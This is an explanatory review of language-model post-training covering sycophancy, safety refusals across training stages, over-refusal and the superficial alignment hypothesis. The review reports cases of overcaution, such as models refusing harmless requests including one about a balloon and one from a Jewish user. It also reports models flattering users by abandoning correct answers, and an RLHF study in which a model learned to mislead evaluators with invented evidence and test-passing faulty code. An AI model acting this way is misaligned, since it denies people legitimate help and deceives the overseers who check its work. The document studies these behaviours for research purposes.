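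Swapping the labels is a poor remedy. The resulting model abandoned only 0.6% of its correct answers, but it learned to imitate a much weaker author, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because some answers reached the length limit before naming an option. It also still gave in 81.7% of the time when the user named a wrong option. The test counts only abandoned correct answers, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score even if it ignored users who were right. The questions were also easy, since even the weakest model had answered them all correctly, and models may give in more often when they are less sure.

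Sycophancy also makes human checking less useful. If a supervisor questions a correct answer and the model withdraws it, the review has added an error. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking only "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers. It attributes these changes to RLHF but didn't examine the models' internals, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

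### Approval without correctness

If raters can't tell when an answer is wrong, RLHF could teach a model to look right more often without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge answers from the same model before and after PPO.

For one task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice. They then ran PPO with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the second task, programming, they started with a fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B and rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only a few simple tests.

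They recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. Each task had 250 questions, and nobody saw the same question twice or knew which model had answered.

| | Passages, general reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
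| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. To keep the last row fair, Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after PPO. The evaluators spent as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

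According to their comments, wrong answers about a passage often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before PPO. After PPO, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing, in one case including made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

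In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result came from errors in the training setup. The code cut the passages so short that about 88% of the questions had no clear answer in the remaining text, and the reward models were not given the passages at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so they could reward almost nothing but persuasiveness.

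Chandna and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and asked for the reasoning before the answer. PPO now raised accuracy to over 70%, compared with about 50% (chance) in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. But even with the cut passages, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original effect also depended on the model or prompt.

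Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passages on purpose, to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source, and that cutting long inputs is common in practice. This is a reasonable way to study weak supervision, but it makes their study poor evidence about RLHF with raters who can check the answers. The new experiment used no human evaluators and covered only one of the three settings. The programming result has not been retested, although there too the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens.

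*RLHS* (2026) tries to make feedback less vulnerable to misleading answers by collecting it after simulating what happens when the user acts on an answer. Confident mistakes are easier to recognise at that point. The paper reports better results than ordinary RLHF in human evaluations and on tests including TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

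## Safety: refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Preference training teaches a model to give people what they ask for, which is a problem when the request is harmful. Developers therefore train the model separately to refuse such requests, and must preserve this behavior through later training stages that mostly reward helping. They also have to keep the model from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

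Besides the unsafe rate, studies often report a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The two don't add up to 100%, because a model can also reply with a warning, a harmless alternative or nonsense. A model can therefore refuse few harmful requests and still have a low unsafe rate.

### How refusals enter each stage

For SFT, developers mix harmful requests paired with polite refusals into the demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.8 million filtered prompts for the Olmo 3 Think models, nearly 80,000 of them from two safety collections. Far fewer safety examples can be enough. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, then complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets.

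Base models may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) examined activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. In chat models, harmful prompts shift the activations in a direction that controls refusal. The matching base models show a similar shift, so supervised fine-tuning seems to teach the model to refuse using a distinction it learned in pretraining.

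Preference pairs can also train a model to refuse. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt three times and each harmless prompt twice, then writes one refusal, as a system instruction requires. The refusal can be the chosen answer to a harmful prompt or the rejected answer to a harmless one.

Preference pairs for safety training don't always contain a safe answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of 73,907 pairs, both answers are unsafe in 32,656 pairs, according to *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026). From those pairs, a model can only learn to prefer one unsafe answer to another. For one of the paper's two models, DPO on the full collection still led to fewer harmful answers than SFT on a different safety dataset. Results for the other model were mixed.

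DPO can also meet its training objective without producing any refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to stop a small Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the model learned to rank nearly every training pair correctly, with a reward margin of 1.0, but the answers it generated didn't change. With $\beta=0.1$, that margin means training multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A refusal that started out a million times less likely than a compliant answer would still be 45 times less likely. The developers then turned to SFT on safety examples.

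Reinforcement learning can include safety directly in the reward. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a reward between 0 and 1. On harmless requests, a refusal scored 0 and a fully helpful answer scored 1. On harmful requests, full compliance scored 0 and a refusal scored 1, with part of the score depending on the visible reasoning. A missing answer always scored 0.

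One method makes random changes to a model's weights and moves towards those that score well. With 30 training prompts, half of them harmful, it cut the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9% and left maths accuracy almost unchanged. GRPO, a more standard algorithm, used the same reward with 1,000 prompts but only reached 15.2%, so a sensible reward doesn't guarantee a safer model. The study had no independent test of over-refusal.

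Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is the best-known early case of safety RLHF. Meta first fine-tuned the model on safe answers to adversarial prompts, then ran RLHF with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. RLHF made the model safer than supervised fine-tuning alone had, and Meta measured no loss of helpfulness. That result is consistent with Llama-2-chat's perfect safety score in the 2023 ratings and the large harmlessness gain in *Secrets of RLHF*. But average helpfulness scores can hide occasional needless refusals. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that the 7B chat model refused 6.62% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, and gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.12% of the toxic ones.

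### Olmo 3 7B at each stage

Latif and colleagues also tested twelve public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, all trained from the same base model. Each checkpoint gave one answer to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked an answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the request. The last column comes from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model that checks whether an answer complies with the request.

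| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench: unsafe | AILuminate: unsafe | SORRY-Bench: complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, RL (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, RL (final) | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
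| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

SFT produced almost all of the Instruct model's improvement in safety. It cut the unsafe rate by 36 points on SORRY-Bench and by about 31 points on AILuminate. DPO then raised the rate on both tests, and reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench but not on AILuminate.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model's rates correspond to about 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 in the final model. When Latif and colleagues ran the SFT checkpoint again with the same settings, its rate was 3.9%, the same as the final model's. The increase on AILuminate is more reliable. The SFT model scored 4.8% and 5.4% in its two runs, and the final model scored roughly double that, at 9.8%.

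Scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge showed a much larger change, with compliance rising from 14.2% after SFT to 24.9% after DPO. But complying with a test request isn't always seriously harmful. Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model, complied 23.2% of the time by this measure, while the other judge rated only 5.5% of its answers unsafe. DPO probably made Olmo 3 more willing to answer in general, and only some of the extra answers were harmful.

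The Think models had higher unsafe rates than the Instruct models at every stage. The two branches used different data and objectives, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of learning to reason.

The RL-Zero models skipped SFT, so they had no examples of refusals to learn from. The general version complied with 89.0% of requests and was more often unsafe than the base model. Training a model to give better answers can therefore make it more dangerous if it isn't also taught when to refuse. The version trained to follow exact instructions had a much lower unsafe rate, but the table doesn't show whether it refused or gave less useful answers.

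### What a base model's safety score means

The base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%, but the other 61% of its responses may not all be refusals. A base model may continue a harmful question with more questions, which the judge counts as safe because they contain no substantive help. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) has a similar rule, under which relevant text that can't directly resolve the request doesn't count as compliance.

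In one experiment, the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint's measured compliance fell to 0.0% at a very high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random. Latif and colleagues attribute the drop to degenerate output, not better safety. A base model's score can likewise reflect both poor answers and real caution, so a fair comparison would report refusals, useless answers and harmful answers separately.

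Some base models refuse harmful requests without any tuning. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) measured refusal rates of 97.5% for a Qwen base model, 47.5% for a Llama one and 29.5% for a Ministral one on 200 direct requests, although *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had said that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Developers may have filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data or added examples of safe behaviour. Later tuning could raise the Qwen model's refusal rate on these direct requests by at most 2.5 percentage points.

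Base models within one family also differ in how often they give harmful answers. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) asked several Qwen2.5 models 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset. The ordinary 7B base model gave harmful answers to 26.1%, compared with 14.3% for its tuned Instruct version. The 7B base model specialised for maths gave harmful answers to 62.6%. A safety gain over a base model therefore depends heavily on which base model the study used.

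### Developers' own safety scores

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 report a safety average after each training stage. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. For Tülu 3 405B, it was 87.7, 85.5 and 86.7. In both cases, the average fell after DPO and partly recovered after reinforcement learning.

The Olmo 3 average combines six tests that don't all measure the same thing. HarmBench and WildGuard-Test check whether the answer contains harmful content. DoAnythingNow, TrustLLM and the harmful half of WildJailbreak count refusals of disguised harmful requests. The harmless half of WildJailbreak counts how often the model answers, and XSTest measures how often it correctly chooses to answer or refuse. Higher scores are better in every row below, and the 7B averages come from applying the same formula to the published scores.

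| Test | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| WildGuard-Test | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| DoAnythingNow | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| TrustLLM | 91.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
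| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| XSTest | 93.0 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Average of six tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 |

After DPO, scores fell most on tests that count refusals, while HarmBench scores rose, so the models may have replaced some refusals with safe answers. That would not explain the whole loss, because safety scores also fell on StrongReject, which measures how much an answer helps with a forbidden request. They fell from 95.5 to 89.3 for the 32B model and from 93.5 to 89.2 for the 7B model.

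DPO also made the 32B model more useful, cutting its refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests from 13.1% after SFT to 0.4%. However, its refusals of harmful requests also fell, by 32 points. The average doesn't show which change mattered more.

An average score can hide a level of caution that makes a model almost unusable. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Ettinger and colleagues tested for comparison, refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its average on the six tests works out at 88.5, close to the 88.9 of Olmo 3.1 32B after DPO, which answered 99.6% of the harmless requests. The difference is clear only in the results for WildJailbreak's harmless requests. K2-V2 still scored a respectable 87.9 on XSTest, which also includes harmless requests.

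The 7B Instruct model's average safety score rose slightly after DPO, but Latif and colleagues found that its unsafe rate also rose. The disagreement is larger for the 7B Think model, whose six-test average rose from 65.8 to 67.7 after DPO and to 70.7 after reinforcement learning, while its unsafe rate in Latif and colleagues' tests rose after DPO. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the claim that DPO makes Olmo 3 less safe holds only for some kinds of request.

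### Why general preference data can wear refusals away

The formula for the ideal RLHF model, which also applies to DPO, shows how a small preference for answering can remove a large share of refusals. Suppose an SFT model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and a reward learned from general preferences scores a direct answer 0.3 points above a refusal. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal model multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{0.3/0.1}\approx20$, so it would answer about half the time. If the refusal scores 0.3 points higher instead, the refusal rate rises to 99.7%.

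Most prompts in general preference data are harmless, and for those an answer should usually be preferred to a refusal. A model that generalizes this preference to harmful requests will refuse them less often, even if no preference pair rewarded a harmful answer. Including safety data can reverse this effect, as it did for PPO and DPO in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured this loss of refusals in a controlled experiment. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on 49 billion tokens, and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens each. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts. They then gave both copies the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals.

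After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. The team then tried several more kinds of training, none aimed at safety. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from a model judge, while those in Chatbot Arena come from human votes. The reinforcement learning tasks were finding greatest common divisors and combining numbers to reach a target. The figures for this further training are falls in the refusal rate, in percentage points.

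| Training after SFT | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL on reaching a target number | 18.2 | 10.5 |

After DPO on UltraFeedback, the two models refused about 57% and 64% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell less after training on the Chatbot Arena votes, but that dataset was smaller and training took about a third as many steps. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training on human preferences is safer than training on a model's preferences.

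Safety text helped preserve refusals only when it came last in training. DPO cut refusals by about 21 points on average in a model trained on web text and then safety text, compared with about 36 points when the order was reversed. Text about values and model behaviour didn't consistently preserve refusals, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. The safety text may have helped because it discussed specific harmful situations, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

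The protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the team added the same amount of safety text to a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. The mature checkpoint with web text still refused about 85% of harmful requests after SFT and DPO. The large losses in the early checkpoint may therefore overstate the losses in a fully pretrained model.

A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases near the start of each answer, and its counts agreed closely with those of a trained classifier. But when the team used the classifier to look for harmful content, they found at most a weak difference between the web-text and safety-text models. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests. It kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less valuable than the ability to pick out harmful requests.

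The source of the preference data also affects safety. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), training on either Tülu 3's preference data or pairs written by weaker models slightly lowered average safety compared with the SFT model. The paper suggests that the prompts may have given the model little chance to learn about safety. One set of pairs lowered safety more than the others, probably because its chosen answers came from a Qwen model that was less safe than the smaller one that wrote the rejected answers. DPO can thus pass on a difference in safety between the two models that wrote the data, just as it passed on a difference in sycophancy in the Olmo 3 experiments.

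Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers for Olmo 3's DPO training, refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, compared with 83.5% for Olmo 3.1 32B after SFT, so it was a poor example for learning to refuse them. However, the effect of DPO also depends on how often the weaker model refused, which Ettinger and colleagues don't report.

### Does training on checkable answers affect safety?

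Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic reduced refusals, but Cho and colleagues report that RLVR left safety essentially unchanged. In their tests of six models trained with RLVR on maths or code, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points. Two other models, trained with SFT on worked reasoning, had a rate of harmful answers 24.8 points higher than that of the assistant they started from. SFT therefore improves safety only when its examples teach safe behaviour.

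Their theory treats an answer as following one of several paths. Let $s$ be the probability that a path leads to a safe answer and $g$ the probability that it earns the reward. For the ideal RLVR model, the formulas in the paper give

$$\text{change in safety}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(s,\;e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's paths. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If unsafe paths earn more reward, safety falls.

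The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on arithmetic can therefore change how a model answers a harmful request, even if that request never appears in training. The drops that Lu and colleagues measured are examples of this.

The average improvement reported by Cho and colleagues came mainly from two models trained from the maths-specialised base model. Training reduced the rate of harmful answers on the BeaverTails questions from 62.6% to 52.6% in one and 38.0% in the other. In three models that started as finished assistants, the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% in the 32B model, from 14.3% to 17.1% in one 7B model and from 14.3% to 14.9% in the other. The rise in the 32B model is too large to be chance. RLVR did much less damage than SFT on reasoning data, but the results don't show that RLVR leaves existing safety training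 intact.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal often comes from the wording of the SFT examples. Refusals in safety datasets tend to open with a stock apology and then give a reason. Kim and Kim suspected that this teaches a model to apologise whenever a prompt contains alarming words. They rewrote 256 safety examples in several ways and fine-tuned the base models on each version. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests from AdvBench and fully answered harmless ones from XSTest.

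| Refusals in the training data | Complied with harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Apology, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| Apology only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason, then apology | 2% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 4% | 80% |

Removing the apology from the training data nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Compliance with the AdvBench requests did not rise, but on a second test of harmful requests it rose from 2% to 6%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. After training on apologies followed by reasons, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on reasons alone, it explained how to blow up the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house.

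The SFT loss is a likely explanation. If every safety example starts with the same apology, the model can lower its loss by learning which words in a request, such as "blow up" or "kill", predict that opening. A reason that names the requested action is harder to predict from one alarming word, so the model has to use more of the request.

In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem by training models to reflect on whether a request is safe before answering. One of their examples of a harmless request is how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). In tests on 15 pretrained models, this step reduced false refusals without lowering safety.

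Finished models still differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two model judges labeled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
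| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata-7B did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation ($r=-0.03$), so a developer can't judge a model's safety or usefulness from how often it refuses requests.

This result is compatible with the trade-off in Olmo 3. Models vary in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so one model can do better than another on both measures. But when training mainly makes a model more willing to answer, as DPO did with Olmo 3.1 32B, it refuses fewer requests of both kinds.

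The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on which answers were harmful, so the middle column is more reliable. An average refusal rate can still hide differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

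## Which words tuning changes, and how much information it adds

OpenAI argued that InstructGPT's brief tuning mostly unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had. Researchers have tested this on other models by checking which words in an answer change after tuning, and by measuring how few examples or bits a base model needs to perform well.

### Ranking the tuned model's words with the base model

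Lin and colleagues, who also produced the six-aspect ratings of Llama 2, compared base and tuned models one token at a time. The tuned model first answers a prompt, choosing its most probable token at each step. For each position $t$ in that answer, the base model receives the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens, then ranks every token in its vocabulary by its probability of coming next. The position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

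Suppose the prompt is "What is the smallest breed of dog?" and the tuned model answers "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." With invented ranks, the comparison might look like this:

| Token | Thank | you | for | asking | ! | The | smallest | breed | is | the | Chihuahua | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the base model | 310 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

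Nine of the 12 positions are unshifted, two are marginal and one is shifted. The base model would rarely have opened with thanks, but given that opening, it names the right dog without tuning. In a real answer about Chihuahuas that Lin and colleagues examined, the breed's name, weight and length were also mostly at unshifted positions.

Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its three most likely. The other 7.8% were shifted, although the paper reports a shifted share of 5% to 7% for the three 7B pairs it tested: Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Only Llama-2-chat had gone through RLHF, so SFT and RLHF models look similar on this measure.

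The shifted tokens were mostly words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry". Some opened a numbered list, and "Remember" introduced a closing reminder.

The two models also agreed more as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked on average within the base model's top five, and late in the answer the base model gave it a probability close to 1. Part of this increase probably isn't due to tuning, because a half-written answer leaves less doubt about what comes next, which should make any two competent models agree more.

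### Why a few changed words can matter

Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning is largely superficial. Their percentages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because at every position the base model continues a good answer that another model began. An answer of 200 tokens with 6% shifted contains 12 shifted tokens. If the base model gave each of those a 10% chance, it would write all 12 by itself about once in a trillion attempts. It doesn't need those exact words to answer well, but one mistake near the start, such as writing a second question, changes the rest of the answer.

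Ranks also don't capture changes in confidence. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 30% and the tuned model gives the same token 99%, the position counts as unshifted, even though the base model will choose a different token 70% of the time when sampling. Tuning could therefore reduce a model's variety or worsen its calibration without shifting any tokens.

The first few tokens can also determine the kind of answer that follows. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that a base model given the first few words of a refusal usually completes the refusal, and that base and tuned models differ most in those first tokens. Changing the opening can therefore greatly lower the rate of unsafe answers while hardly affecting the share of shifted tokens.

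In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested directly how much a few tokens matter, by swapping them between models. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR on maths. At each position of the RLVR model's answers, they measured how far the two models' next-token probabilities differed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,m\big),\qquad m=\tfrac12\big(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi_{\text{RL}}\big)$$

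The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. With only two possible tokens, changing their probabilities from 60/40 to 50/50 gives about 0.005, and reversing them from 90/10 to 10/90 gives about 0.37. The team treated values above 0.1 as high.

On problems from the AIME competition, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one RLVR model and more than 98% for the other. The model with more changes was trained without a KL penalty and with looser limits on each update. Large changes were most common at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end.

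The team then let the base model write the solutions but had the RLVR model choose a small fraction of the tokens. As that fraction grew, the base model gradually recovered the gains from RLVR. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RLVR model's solutions, accuracy fell to the base model's level. So a small share of changed tokens can account for nearly all of a large improvement.

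These tokens included more than style words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though the models' predictions differed little almost everywhere else it appeared, so its place in the reasoning mattered more than the word itself. RLVR mostly moved probability between tokens that were already likely under the base model, which supports the idea that the base model could already reach the better solutions. The experiment covered only reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show how many tokens account for a gain in rated helpfulness.

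How much tuning changes also depends on the training method. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues repeated the token comparison on models they had fine-tuned themselves in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024). LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, changed few tokens, mainly in the first 5% of each sentence. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to up to 326,000 made almost no difference to the size of this change or to GPT-4's ratings. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all or most of the weights, changed far more tokens throughout the sentence and often made the answers less factually correct.

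The Qwen team also found that SFT changed many more positions than RLVR did. Lin and colleagues' 5% to 7% therefore applies to three particular models, and another tuning run could change a much larger share.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. This idea that tuning adds little became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

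They therefore fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied, but all the answers were in the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Those three were built on different base models from LIMA's, so these results can't separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining. A fairer comparison used LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples. The workers tended to prefer LIMA to that model.

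In a test on a 7B model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. The number of examples seemed to matter much less than their quality and variety.

The clearest evidence that tuning mostly draws on abilities learned in pretraining came from conversations with LIMA. Its training set contained no dialogues, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so it must have learned most of that ability in pretraining.

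Training on a few examples was less effective for safety. With 13 refusals in its training set, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when the harmful purpose was implied than when the request was openly improper.

Most of this evidence comes from people or models judging how good an answer looks, and the prompts were mainly requests for advice, explanations and creative writing. A model tuned for style should score well on such a test whether or not it gained any skill from the tuning.

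### Gains that continue with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the same claim on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing amounts of data for maths, code, multi-step questions and instruction following. Scores kept rising, roughly as a power law in the number of examples $D$:

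$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 4, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times as much data would multiply the score by $10^{1/4}\approx1.8$. A model at 20% would rise to 36% after one tenfold increase and to 63% after a second. A third would take it past 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake to show what was improving. After 100 examples, the models' formatting improved little, so they might have seemed fully trained at a glance, but they kept making fewer reasoning mistakes as the training data grew.

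They then compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o chose between their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study.

| Test | LIMA data: correct | Task data: correct | LIMA data preferred | Task data preferred | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
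| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On maths, the judge preferred the LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of the problems, although that model was usually wrong. The task-trained model was the only one to be right on at least 31.8% of the problems, so the judge must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of them. The terse style of the maths examples may have counted against the task-trained model. Someone looking only at win rates could therefore conclude that 1,000 general examples are enough, but the accuracy results show that they are not.

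The team also tested whether tuning helps a model use facts that weren't in its pretraining data. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a version tuned on older multi-step questions.

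| How the model received the events | Base: direct | Tuned: direct | Base: further step | Tuned: further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on them | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the tuned model was better at both learning and using new facts. The evidence on learning is weak, since the tuned model was already well ahead before either model received the events, and fine-tuning on them raised both models' scores by similar amounts. There is better evidence on use, because putting the event in the prompt raised the tuned model's score on the harder questions by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model.

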